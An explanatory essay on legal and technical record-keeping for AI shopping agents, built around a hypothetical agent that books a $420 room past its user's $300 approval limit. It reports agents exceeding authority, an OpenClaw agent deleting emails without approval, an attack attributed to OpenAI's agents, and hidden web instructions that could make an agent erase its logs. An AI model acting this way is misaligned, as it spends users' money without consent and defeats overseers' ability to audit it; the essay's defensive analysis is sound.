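A certificate would create a presumption that the agent complies, though evidence could rebut it. A certification body can't get most of its revenue from a single provider or platform. But it could get a fifth of its revenue from each of five providers, so it might still depend on the companies it assesses.

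The FTC would treat a violation like a breach of its own rules against unfair or deceptive practices, and would count each affected user separately when setting a fine. An operator that lost 10,000 customers' logs could face a fine based on 10,000 violations. The FTC would be unlikely to act over one missing log and a $420 booking.

Dana could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives her no right to sue. Senator Mark Warner's bill on AI-generated sexual abuse images, which he announced the same day, does let survivors sue, according to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). The AI AGENT Act would override state law only where the two were inconsistent, so Dana could still bring a claim under her contract or agency law.

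Goodman worries about giving the FTC this role now that the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), has upheld the president's power to fire members of independent commissions. The registration requirement in particular may depend on the FTC being more independent than it now is. The worry is reasonable, because an agency that decides which agents may enter the largest platforms has considerable power over the companies that make those agents.

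### Users who run their own agents

The draft's definition of a provider includes anyone who runs an agent for personal use. Someone who ran OpenClaw on a laptop to shop on a large platform would have to register with the FTC before the agent used the platform's interface. That person would also have to take reasonable measures to ensure that the agent kept records, which it would owe only to them.

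The draft's definition of a provider could produce odd results. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes a February 2026 case in which a security researcher at Meta reported that her OpenClaw agent had deleted emails after she told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval. If she ran the agent herself and her email service was a large platform, the draft would make her the provider of the agent that disobeyed her. The FTC would be unlikely to pursue her for that, but the definition would allow it.

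Warner's office wants registration to keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, and cites the app connected with the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Treating these users as providers also gives them the same access as companies, so a platform couldn't reserve its interface for commercial agents. Congress could keep both benefits by letting individuals register with a short declaration and exempting them from duties they would owe only to themselves.

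The draft gives hotels and other counterparties no right to an agent's records, no matter who runs the agent. A hotel in a dispute with someone who runs an agent at home would have to go to court to see the log on that person's laptop.

### What the bill leaves out

The draft and the broker-dealer rules have almost opposite strengths.

| | AI AGENT Act (June draft) | Broker-dealer rules |
|---|---|---|
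| When to make the record | In real time | At the time of the transaction |
| Required contents | "Actions taken" | A detailed list, including times and any use of discretion |
| Retention period | None | Three years for an order ticket |
| Protection from alteration | None | Unalterable storage or an audit trail |
| What the customer can see | All records of actions, on request | Confirmations and statements, but not the order ticket |
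| Can the customer have records deleted? | Yes | No |

The draft sets no retention period, so an operator could log the $420 booking in real time, delete the entry a week later and claim to have complied. The draft also sets no deadline for answering a request. The FTC would have to write regulations within a year of enactment, and it could use them to fill both gaps.

The draft would also have NIST, the federal standards agency, work on "auditable records" of agents' actions. But Genasci Smith and colleagues note that no provider would have to adopt NIST's standards for verifying what a user has delegated. They propose making compliance a condition of registration, which would be a simple and useful amendment.

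Neither version of the bill has a rule for dividing losses among the user, the seller, the platform and the provider, or for determining when an agent's purchase legally binds the user. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The June draft would set up a working group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm from agents' fraud, misuse or mistakes. But the group would consider only harm to "businesses and the Government", so it wouldn't consider harm to Dana.

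The record-keeping duty covers only an agent's actions, which ordinary software can already log. Goodman's main objection is that the technology can't yet produce reliable records of what an agent did and why. Goodman adds that when several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to one of them. Goodman is right about the "why", because models' own explanations are unreliable, but the duty doesn't require records of an agent's reasons.

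The missing reasons matter more for the duty of loyalty. If the agent chose a hotel that pays the operator a commission, it might have misread what Dana wanted or favoured the operator, and Goodman expects the two explanations to be hard to tell apart. Goodman doesn't consider the problem fatal, because Congress can push the development of better auditing.

The bill has attracted little visible support. The endorsements that Warner's office published with *A Framework for America's AI Future* are for his other bills, on data centres, worker retraining and doctoral programmes. Warner argues that under the bill start-ups could compete with the biggest technology companies and users could change agents without losing access to platforms.

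Warner also cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents when he introduced the bill. The bill would not have covered those agents, because no user had authorised them to deal with a platform, though the attack is still a good argument for better logging.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The EU AI Act requires logs only for "high-risk" AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider (Article 19) and the deployer (Article 26(6)) must each keep the logs for at least six months.

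*Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. Dana's operator would normally be a provider.

Each company has to keep only the logs it controls. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep logs "to the extent such logs are under their control", and the Act limits the provider's duty in a similar way. When an agent is hosted, the operator usually controls the logs. Suppose a recruitment agency pays for a hosted agent that screens job applicants. The agency is the deployer, but the logs are on the operator's servers, so the operator has to keep them as the provider. If the agency ran the same agent on its own servers, it would have to keep the logs itself.

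It makes sense to limit the duty to logs a company controls, since it can't preserve files it can't reach, but the limit creates a loophole. A company could let a supplier store and erase its logs, then say it never controlled them. A regulator might answer that a company controls any log it can demand under a contract, but the wording leaves that unclear. The SEC's rules avoid the problem by holding a broker-dealer responsible for its records wherever they are.

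The loophole could be wider for general-purpose agents. Under Article 25, a company that uses an ordinary AI system for a high-risk purpose can become its provider. An employer that used a hosted assistant to screen applicants could therefore take on the provider's duties while the logs stayed on the operator's servers, and the operator might have no duty under Article 19 to keep them.

### Why the EU Act would not help Dana

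Dana would have no duty to keep logs, because the definition of a deployer, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, excludes people who use AI in "a personal non-professional activity". But Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) would also give her no right to see the operator's logs. They exist mainly so that companies and regulators can monitor a system's risks.

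The logging duties probably wouldn't apply to Dana's agent anyway. According to the National Law Review, the high-risk category includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Hotel booking and ordinary shopping are not on the list. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that even in the listed fields, not every AI system is high-risk. If Dana borrowed the $1,000, the system that assessed her credit could be high-risk, but the agent that spent the money would not be.

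Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that a list of intended uses suits agents poorly, which have continuing access to sensitive data across many services. An agent can also cause harm that the list doesn't cover, for example by favouring sellers that pay the operator a commission.

The criticism is fair, but adding every shopping agent to the high-risk list would be excessive. Providers of high-risk systems must also complete a conformity assessment, affix a CE mark and register, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. A separate logging duty for any agent that spends money would address Dana's problem while requiring much less of providers.

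### The new dates

The logging duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI. According to ComplexDiscovery, it took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned, despite the delay to the Act's logging requirements. A job applicant rejected with the help of an AI system may therefore be entitled to an explanation more than a year before the Act requires anyone to keep the logs behind the decision.

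When the duties do apply, the six-month minimum may be too short. If an agent logged a booking for a Christmas trip on 3 June, the minimum period would end on 3 December, before the family left. The Act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which could be longer, but the company is the first to judge what is appropriate. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can also change the period. A draft international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, may provide more detail on what logs should contain. It entered its final ballot on 28 August 2026.

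### Singapore and Colorado

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what agents can do, decide which actions need a person's approval, and give users the information they need to use agents responsibly. Dana's $300 limit is the kind of approval point it recommends. But the framework is voluntary, so a customer could not rely on it to demand a log.

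Colorado enacted the first comprehensive US state law on AI in 2024, then repealed and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, the new law imposes narrower duties centred on transparency and limits consumers' rights over automated decisions.

### Stanford's proposal for a duty of loyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues, writing for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI in August 2026, want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents. They doubt courts would impose one under existing agency law, because users don't directly control those companies. The comparison with brokers suggests they are too pessimistic, but a statute would spare Dana from arguing that existing law already imposes the duty.

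The companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees. They could not steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harmed the users' interests. They could use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. They would also need the user's consent before the agent took certain high-stakes actions.

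The proposal has no separate duty to keep records, though its other duties would be hard to enforce without one. If the operator claimed that Dana had consented to the $420 booking, someone would need evidence of what she had been asked. The duty would also fall on a separate model developer, which might have no record of the booking.

Genasci Smith and colleagues don't expect private lawsuits to be enough, because users can't see most breaches and usually lose too little to sue. They would therefore also require companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC, including unauthorised actions and financial damage, with deadlines that depend on severity. One of their examples is an agent that books an expensive partner hotel. But companies with poor logs will know about fewer incidents and so report fewer, which means the reporting rule would favour them unless the law also required companies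 to keep records.

The duty of loyalty would apply only when an agent acted with authority a user had delegated. Genasci Smith and colleagues take this limit from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions.

They would start with regulated sectors such as healthcare and finance, where companies already have experience balancing duties to clients against duties to shareholders. Travel bookings like Dana's probably wouldn't be covered at first, even though one of their examples of disloyalty is a travel agent that books an affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper and better ones. Broker-dealers already have to follow detailed record-keeping rules, while operators that book hotels have no comparable rules.

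## Can records held by different companies prove what the agent was allowed to do?

Even if operators had record-keeping rules as detailed as those for brokers, the rules would cover only the operator's own files. Dana's $420 booking also went through a booking site and a bank. All three companies can have accurate records of the booking, and Dana may still be unable to prove that she never allowed it.

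An article from The Conversation, reprinted by the South African technology site Stuff, gives a similar example. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not buy it, and the agent buys one. The shop has an order from the user's account, the operator has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge, but nothing in the three records connects the charge to the task.

Dana's records might look like this.

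| Company | What it recorded | How it identifies the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | "Ask before any single booking above $300"; "hotel, $420, completed" | User 88213 |
| Booking site | One room, two nights, $420 | Order H-5521 |
| Bank | $420 paid to the booking site on 3 June | Card ending 4417 |

An investigator could probably match these records by date and amount, because Dana made only one $420 booking. Matching would be much harder if the operator paid for thousands of customers with a few company cards. But a match shows only which charge belongs to which booking. Only the operator's files contain the $300 limit, so the booking site couldn't check the limit before the sale and can't verify the operator's account of it afterwards.

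Records can fail to connect even inside one company. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. The system logged the agents' tool calls, but an internal audit found that nobody could trace them to the applicants' cases. Guda and colleagues concluded that all records of a case should carry the same case number. The lender could require that of its own systems, but Dana's operator can't tell a bank what to put in its records.

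### Access to an account is not permission for a task

Dana may have connected her agent to the booking site through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use an account without learning the password. The site gives the program an access token to present with its requests. Dana might have approved the connection weeks before the trip. The agent could use that token to book a $42 room or a $4,200 one, because her limit was in her message to the operator and not in the token.

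*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on this problem. It argues that software should check permission each time an agent uses a tool, since an agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for a particular request. The review found few documented systems that could reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated, and let the person contest it later.

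OAuth itself isn't the obstacle, because it can be extended to allow much narrower permissions. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, describes one such extension, Rich Authorization Requests. Another specification, Transaction Tokens, aims to pass the details of a permission from one program to the next.

Many people give the agent their own password. If Dana did this, the booking site's records would show that she logged in and booked the room herself. An ordinary "bearer" token isn't much better evidence, because anyone who obtains a copy can use it.

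### A permission that travels with the booking

The article in Stuff proposes a design that would connect the records. It begins before the agent does any work. The operator keeps Dana's original message and translates it into rules that another company's software can apply:

- **Task reference:** 7Q4-K2M
- **Total spending:** up to $1,000
- **Any single booking above $300:** only with Dana's approval
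- **Passing authority to another agent:** not allowed
- **Expires:** 10 June

Dana reads and approves the rules. The operator then puts them into an authorisation record, which also identifies her account and the agent, and digitally signs the record. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a matching public key. If somebody later changed $300 to $500, the signature would no longer match the record.

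The agent sends the task reference with every request, and each company saves it with its own entry. Engineers already use similar identifiers to follow one operation through several computer systems. The reference gives the agent no authority by itself, and it contains no name or account number. But even a random code can reveal that several purchases belong to the same person, so it should expire soon and go only to companies involved in the task.

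The booking site checks the rules before it takes the money. The $180 booking passes. The site refuses the $420 booking unless it has evidence of Dana's approval, such as a second signed record with the same reference, the hotel, the price and the time. This design gives the booking site a copy of Dana's approval, which otherwise only the operator might have.

Finally, each company logs what happened. The booking site records the agent, the reference, the rule it checked, the time and the result. The bank saves the reference with the payment. Dana gets a plain-language receipt, which might show that her agent tried to book a $420 room and the site refused because she hadn't approved it.

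A seller can check a limit on one booking more easily than a limit on the whole trip. Four bookings of $290 at four sites would each pass the $300 test and together cost $1,160. Someone who sees all the payments, such as the operator or the bank, would have to keep the running total.

The design also relies on the operator's signature, which proves that the operator issued the rules but not that Dana agreed to them. Her own signature, made with a key on her phone for example, would be better evidence that she agreed.

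### How a hash chain reveals changes

A signature protects the authorisation record, but an employee could still change the operator's log after Dana complained. The log therefore needs to be tamper-evident, meaning that others can detect a later change, and one way to do this is with a hash chain.

A hash, or fingerprint, is always the same for the same data, and changing even one letter of the data produces a different one. In a hash chain, the calculation for each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it:

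fingerprint 2 = hash(entry 2 + fingerprint 1)

The operator's log of Dana's three bookings might look like this, with invented four-character fingerprints. (SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters.)

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13:58:20, hotel, $180, completed; approval requested: no | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:02:11, hotel, $420, completed; approval requested: no | 7c1e | b904 |
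| 3 | 14:09:45, booking, $90, completed; approval requested: no | b904 | 2fd8 |

Suppose an employee changes "no" to "yes" in entry 2. The entry's fingerprint changes from b904 to, say, 51aa, but entry 3 still contains b904. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

The employee could hide the change by also recalculating entry 3, which a computer can do almost instantly. The chain would then be consistent, but it would no longer end in 2fd8. Dana can catch this only if someone outside the operator already has the original final fingerprint. The operator could print that fingerprint on her receipt or send it to the booking site with each payment.

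A hash chain shows that the log has changed but not who changed it. The audit trail for broker-dealers does record who made the change, so an operator could use both.

### What intact records can't prove

A hash chain, like an audit trail, preserves its first entry whether it is true or false, so Madoff could have recorded his invented trades in a valid chain.

A chain also can't show that an entry was never written. Deleting entry 2 would break the chain, but if the software had never logged the $420 booking, the chain would run from the $180 booking to the $90 one without a gap. The linked records would help, because the booking site and the bank would have entries with Dana's task reference that were missing from the operator's log. They would help less with actions that leave no record at another company, such as a search of the operator's own list of hotels.

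The records can also be complete and genuine but contain the wrong rule. Dana asked to approve "any single booking above $300". Suppose the operator's software translated this as "above $300 per night". Her room cost $210 a night for two nights, or $420 in total, so the booking site would accept it without her approval. All the signatures would be valid and the logs intact. An investigator could discover the mistake only by comparing the rule with Dana's original words, so the operator has to keep both.

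Dana's approval of the translated rules is some protection, but she might not notice "per night". NIST's blog post warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests click "allow" without thinking. A signed approval proves that Dana pressed a button, but it is weaker evidence that she understood what she was approving, especially if it was the twentieth request that day.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

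A program separate from the agent should write the log, and the agent shouldn't have permission to edit it. An agent's own account of its work is unreliable, and hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent delete log entries.

*Right to History* presents PunkGo, a working system that independent researcher Jing Zhang built on this principle. The agent submits each action to a small trusted program called a kernel, which checks whether the agent may take that action and can hold it until a person approves. Only the kernel can add entries to the log. Some details, such as how much output a command produced, come from whoever submits the action, so the kernel can't guarantee that everything in an entry is true.

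PunkGo arranges its fingerprints in a Merkle tree instead of a chain. It combines the fingerprints of entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint, the root, represents the whole log. To prove that the $420 booking is in the log, the operator would need to supply only one neighbouring fingerprint from each level of the tree. A log of 10,000 entries has 14 levels, and each fingerprint takes 32 bytes, so the proof takes 448 bytes. With a simple chain, the person checking might have to work through thousands of entries. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged.

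In Zhang's tests, PunkGo handled about 400 actions a second and took less than 1.3 milliseconds to process a typical one, a delay Dana wouldn't notice. A large operator would need to run many copies of it, but speed doesn't look like a good reason to go without a protected log.

PunkGo would need changes before it could enforce Dana's instruction, because its rules for human approval select actions by type and target, such as changing a certain file, not by price. Zhang also designed it for people who run agents on their own computers, and it doesn't protect against someone with full control of the machine, who could stop the kernel, edit the stored entries and build a new tree. When the agent is hosted, the operator has that control, so PunkGo would protect Dana's log from the agent but not from the operator. As future work, Zhang suggests using secure hardware and keeping copies of the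 root elsewhere. The copies would serve the same purpose as the fingerprint on Dana's receipt.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) already specifies part of the cross-company design. Google announced it on 16 September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the agent's permission into two signed documents, called mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. The Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle it. Both include a hash of the seller's final offer, so an agent can't use a mandate for one offer to accept another. The seller and the payment processor issue receipts showing whether they accepted the mandates.

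If Dana is present, she sees the final offer and approves it. If she isn't, she can approve limits in advance in an "open" mandate, and the agent signs for the final purchase with its own key. The seller and the payment companies must then check the purchase against her limits.

AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary code, not a language model, must perform the checks and run the screen where Dana gives her approval.

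Dana's instruction would fit this system well because she could approve spending up to $300 in advance and anything more expensive in person. If the agent tried to buy the $420 room using only the advance approval, the seller would have to reject the purchase and issue a receipt with the reason.

However, the specification has weaknesses. It lets companies accept a mandate signed by an operator on a trusted list instead of by the user, which again leaves them with only the operator's claim about what Dana approved. It also has a rule against the agent using one open mandate for several successful purchases, so Dana's trip would apparently need a separate mandate for each booking. That rule depends on compliance by the agent, the least trusted party in AP2, although a payment company could also refuse to accept the same mandate twice.

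In a dispute, an investigator recalculates the hashes and checks that the mandates and receipts belong together. If they do, the records are evidence of what Dana and each company saw. One of AP2's main aims is to help payment networks establish liability, but it has no rule of its own for who should bear the $420 loss.

AP2 also doesn't specify how long companies must keep the documents or how anyone can retrieve them. The agent or the seller may be able to supply the Checkout Mandate, but Dana's bank has no automatic way to get it from them. The specification describes such a method as very useful. It doesn't list Dana among the parties that may be able to supply either mandate, so she might have to rely on the companies in the dispute for her evidence. The specification also doesn't cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another.

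Valid signatures also leave some legal questions open. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can't establish who is legally responsible for an agent or whether someone validly granted its authority. If Dana had used her employer's account without permission, for example, every signature might still be valid. The paper proposes a registry that would connect each agent to a legally responsible person or company. This would help a hotel that didn't know whose agent it had dealt with. It would help Dana less, because she already knows who her operator is and needs to prove what she told it.

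### NIST starts with agents inside organisations

Companies need common standards to connect their records. The AI AGENT Act would give NIST part of the job of setting them, but as Stuff points out, the bill wouldn't expressly require a connected chain of evidence from the user's instruction to the payment.

In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They ask how agents can log their actions and intentions in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner", and how to connect those actions to a person's authorisation. Both questions are central to Dana's dispute.

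However, the project would begin with agents inside organisations, because an organisation has more control over its agents and the systems they use. Suggested examples are agents that help office staff, analyse security data or develop software. The first stage would exclude outside agents from untrusted sources, but a later stage could cover agents that individuals use or that deal with the public.

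Starting within one organisation makes technical sense because an employer can give every agent an identity and make all its systems use the same task reference. But a method that relies on one organisation controlling everything may not work between Dana's operator, a booking site and a bank. In its August post, NIST also calls consumer agents the greater challenge and concludes that people will keep sharing their passwords unless the secure method is the easy one.

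*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session on 10 November, reports that the concept paper received more than 600 formal responses. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. The guidelines should make it harder for a thief to use Dana's token, but the agent that booked the $420 room already had permission to use that token. A second blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October.

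The project was still at the planning stage in November. Its web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments and invites more, but the draft project description has not yet been published. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI.) The project plans to produce a practice guide, which companies could ignore. Even if NIST takes up consumer agents later, a booking site would still need a reason to check Dana's limit before accepting her money.

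## Who may see the records, and when may they be deleted?

Dana can't use even well-linked records if the operator has deleted them or won't let her see them. Operators' own policies largely determine who may see records and when they may be deleted, though data protection law and the courts sometimes override those policies.

### What two large operators keep

OpenAI and Anthropic let consumers decide how long their chats last. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a saved chat stays in the account until the user deletes it. OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, and its support staff can't restore it. OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app* gives the same 30-day period for its coding agent, as does Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* for consumer versions of Claude.

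Terms for businesses vary more. According to Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*, the company keeps chats indefinitely unless the customer chooses a shorter period. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* covers the activity feed, a list of events that a company's compliance staff can retrieve. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets a 30-day limit on storage for developers who send prompts to Claude from their own products.

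| Record | Normal period | Some exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Saved ChatGPT or Codex chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Security or legal duties; data already de-identified |
| Claude chat, consumer plan | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Two years if Anthropic's safety systems flag it; five years, de-identified, if the user allows training |
| Claude chat, Enterprise plan | Indefinitely, or a period of at least 30 days that the customer sets | Flagged content; legal duties |
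| Claude activity feed | Six years | Records events only while the customer has the feature on |
| Prompts and outputs sent through Anthropic's developer interface | 30 days | Policy enforcement; legal duties; other agreements |

If Dana's operator is a start-up that uses Claude through the developer interface, Anthropic will normally have deleted its copy of the prompts a month after the booking. The start-up's log would then be the only detailed record, and the start-up decides how long to keep it.

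A business can easily misjudge what it has kept. The retention periods an Enterprise customer sets for Claude chats don't apply to Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running customers' agents. OpenAI's help page for its cloud browser gives no retention period for screenshots, although the retired ChatGPT agent kept deleted ones for up to 90 days. Dana couldn't tell from that page how long OpenAI would keep an image of the hotel's checkout screen.

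### What a principal can export

According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, people with personal accounts can download their chat history and other account data. The file can take seven days to arrive, and the usual download link expires after 24 hours. Users of Business and Enterprise accounts can't export anything themselves and have to ask whoever manages the account. If Dana had booked the trip through her work account, she would need her employer's help to get her own approval messages.

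Business administrators can get much more. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) describes traces of every agent run, plus logs of calls to connected apps and changes to the agent's memory. By default, these agents need a person's approval before they change anything in another system, but OpenAI's list of logged events has no separate entry for that approval, so an investigator might have to look for it in the trace.

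OpenAI's compliance logs for ChatGPT agent omitted the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task. Developers have a commercial reason to withhold this text, since competitors could train their own models on it. The omission matters little to the dispute over approval, which depends on the messages between Dana and the agent. It would matter more if she wanted to know why the agent had picked that hotel, although a model's written reasoning is unreliable evidence of why it made a choice.

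The operator's own staff may also see the records. OpenAI allowed authorised employees and contractors to view ChatGPT agent content, including screenshots, to investigate abuse, help users, handle legal matters or, unless the user had opted out, improve its models. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a log in which business customers can see when Anthropic's staff viewed their prompts and responses. A similar log for consumers would let Dana check whether anyone had opened her file after she complained.

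### What data protection law adds

If Dana lived in the EU, she wouldn't have to rely on the operator's export button. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, normally free and within a month. They can also ask who has received the data and how long the company plans to keep it. The log entry for the $420 booking and any request for Dana's approval are personal data because they concern an identifiable person.

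The EU's Court of Justice has read this right generously. In a 2023 case against the Austrian data protection authority, it held that a copy must reproduce the data faithfully and intelligibly, which can require extracts from documents or even whole documents. An operator therefore couldn't send Dana a one-line summary if she needed the log entries to make sense of it. In *FT v DW*, also from 2023, the court held that a patient could have a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a claim against the dentist. Dana could likewise ask for the log in order to use it against the operator. (In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection, which could make such requests harder.)

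Despite this right, an operator can withhold parts of a trace to protect trade secrets or other people's data, but it can't withhold everything for those reasons. It also doesn't have to create logs that don't already exist. Only individuals have the right, so a company whose agent overspent would have to rely on its contract to get the records.

California's Consumer Privacy Act gives residents a similar right to the "specific pieces" of personal information that a business has collected about them. The business has 45 days to answer and can extend that to 90. But the Act covers only businesses above a certain size and those that trade heavily in personal data, so a small start-up may be exempt.

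Under the GDPR, Dana should ask the controller, the party that decides how the data is used, because it has to answer requests. A processor handles data on the controller's instructions and only has to help the controller answer. The operator is normally the controller when Dana signs up as a private customer. If her employer provides the agent, the employer is normally the controller, so she should ask it first. A separate model developer usually acts as a processor for the operator, but it may be a controller for records it keeps for its own purposes. The logs described in OpenAI's *Your data* are a possible example. OpenAI keeps them to detect misuse by developers' products, and they may contain prompts and responses.

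Access rights also help people who never had an account. If a son in the EU uses an agent to arrange his mother's care, she can ask the operator for the data about her, but the AI AGENT Act would give rights only to him. The operator would have to confirm her identity and might remove her son's private messages from the copy it gives her.

### Regulators, opponents and the hotel

A European data protection authority can order an operator to provide any information the authority needs for an investigation. In the US, the FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which resembles a subpoena. Dana could complain to either agency, but neither would have to give her what it found.

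If the hotel sued Dana in a US federal court, it could request any relevant documents in her "possession, custody, or control". She can export her chat, so a court would probably expect her to produce it. She has less control over a trace that the operator refuses to show her. ComplexDiscovery describes control over logs held by a supplier as unsettled, and notes that the Stored Communications Act may restrict attempts to get them directly from the operator. That 1986 law stops some communications services from giving message contents to private litigants, but it is unclear how far it covers AI agents. A $420 case would probably go to a small claims court, where the parties usually have little power to demand documents from each other.

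Without a lawsuit, the hotel generally has no right to see the operator's files, but the operator may choose to share them. Anthropic's February 2025 privacy policy allowed the company to disclose personal data to third parties "in connection with claims, disputes[,] or litigation", even without a subpoena. An operator with similar terms could share records with the hotel even if it hadn't shown them to Dana.

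The hotel has a fair claim to proof that Dana approved the booking. It has no good reason to see the rest of the trace, which might reveal her total budget or which rival hotels she considered. A signed approval covering only this purchase would give the hotel the proof it needs.

### When deletion destroys evidence

The GDPR requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as they need it. These principles protect Dana's family from a leak of their travel plans, but they can also leave her without the records she needs to win the dispute.

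Suppose she deletes the chat on 10 June, a week after the booking. Under a 30-day rule it would be gone by 10 July. If the $420 appears on a credit card statement sent on 30 June, US law gives her 60 days, until 29 August, to dispute it in writing. She could therefore lose her evidence seven weeks before the deadline.

The GDPR deals with part of this conflict. A company can refuse to erase data that it needs for a legal claim. Under Article 18, a person who needs data for a claim can also ask a company to keep it when the company no longer needs it. Dana could therefore stop a planned deletion if she knew about it in time. The AI AGENT Act has no similar safeguard in its exception for records that the user has told the agent to delete.

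### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A much larger conflict arose when The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. They wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, and some of it might have been in chats that users had deleted. On 13 May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

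The order covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as most developers, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or developers whose contracts stopped OpenAI from storing any of their data. Large customers could therefore still delete their records when ordinary users could not.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October it said it was still storing some data from April to September, but no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Only a small legal and security team could access the stored data. If a user deleted a chat that summer and later needed it, an export would not have included it, even though OpenAI might still have had a copy.

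OpenAI called the order an overreach based on speculation. The publishers could reasonably answer that nobody can show what is in deleted chats before looking at them. But the order had a serious drawback, because it suspended deletion for a huge number of people who had nothing to do with the case. A dispute like Dana's doesn't need such a broad order, because the account and booking involved are already known.

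In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, and the district judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026. The sample came from December 2022 to November 2024, so it was separate from the chats OpenAI preserved in 2025. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) cited the January ruling for the view that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they "voluntarily disclosed" to an AI platform that keeps them in the normal course of business.

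That reasoning applies less well to an agent's trace than to a chat. Dana chose what to type, but her agent may also have opened her email to find her children's birth dates. Removing her name from the trace might not hide who she is, because the dates, route and hotel together could identify her family.

### Are conversations with an AI privileged?

*Heppner* concerned a stronger claim to secrecy, attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to prepare about 31 documents on his possible defence. His lawyers hadn't asked him to. The FBI seized the documents from his home under a search warrant, so the government didn't need Anthropic's copies. Heppner argued that the privilege kept prosecutors from reading the documents.

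Rakoff rejected the claim at a hearing on 10 February 2026 and explained why in a written opinion a week later. His main reason was that Claude is not a lawyer. He added that Heppner could not expect confidentiality, since Anthropic's policy allowed it to train on users' data and disclose it to others. Heppner also hadn't sought legal advice from Claude, and sending the results to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. The documents didn't qualify for the separate protection for "work product" (material prepared for litigation) because his lawyers had neither prepared nor requested them.

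Claude is not a lawyer. That is hard to dispute, and it was enough to decide the privilege claim. The argument from Anthropic's policy is weaker, because email companies also reserve the right to disclose messages in some circumstances, and courts don't generally treat a client's email to a lawyer as public for that reason.

A federal court in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case decided a week before the written opinion in *Heppner*. It held that work-product protection covered the use of ChatGPT by a plaintiff who had no lawyer. The court regarded ChatGPT as a tool, so using it did not amount to showing the material to an opponent. The federal rule for civil cases expressly covers documents that a party prepares, so this result is easier to justify than it would be in a criminal case. Neither ruling binds other courts.

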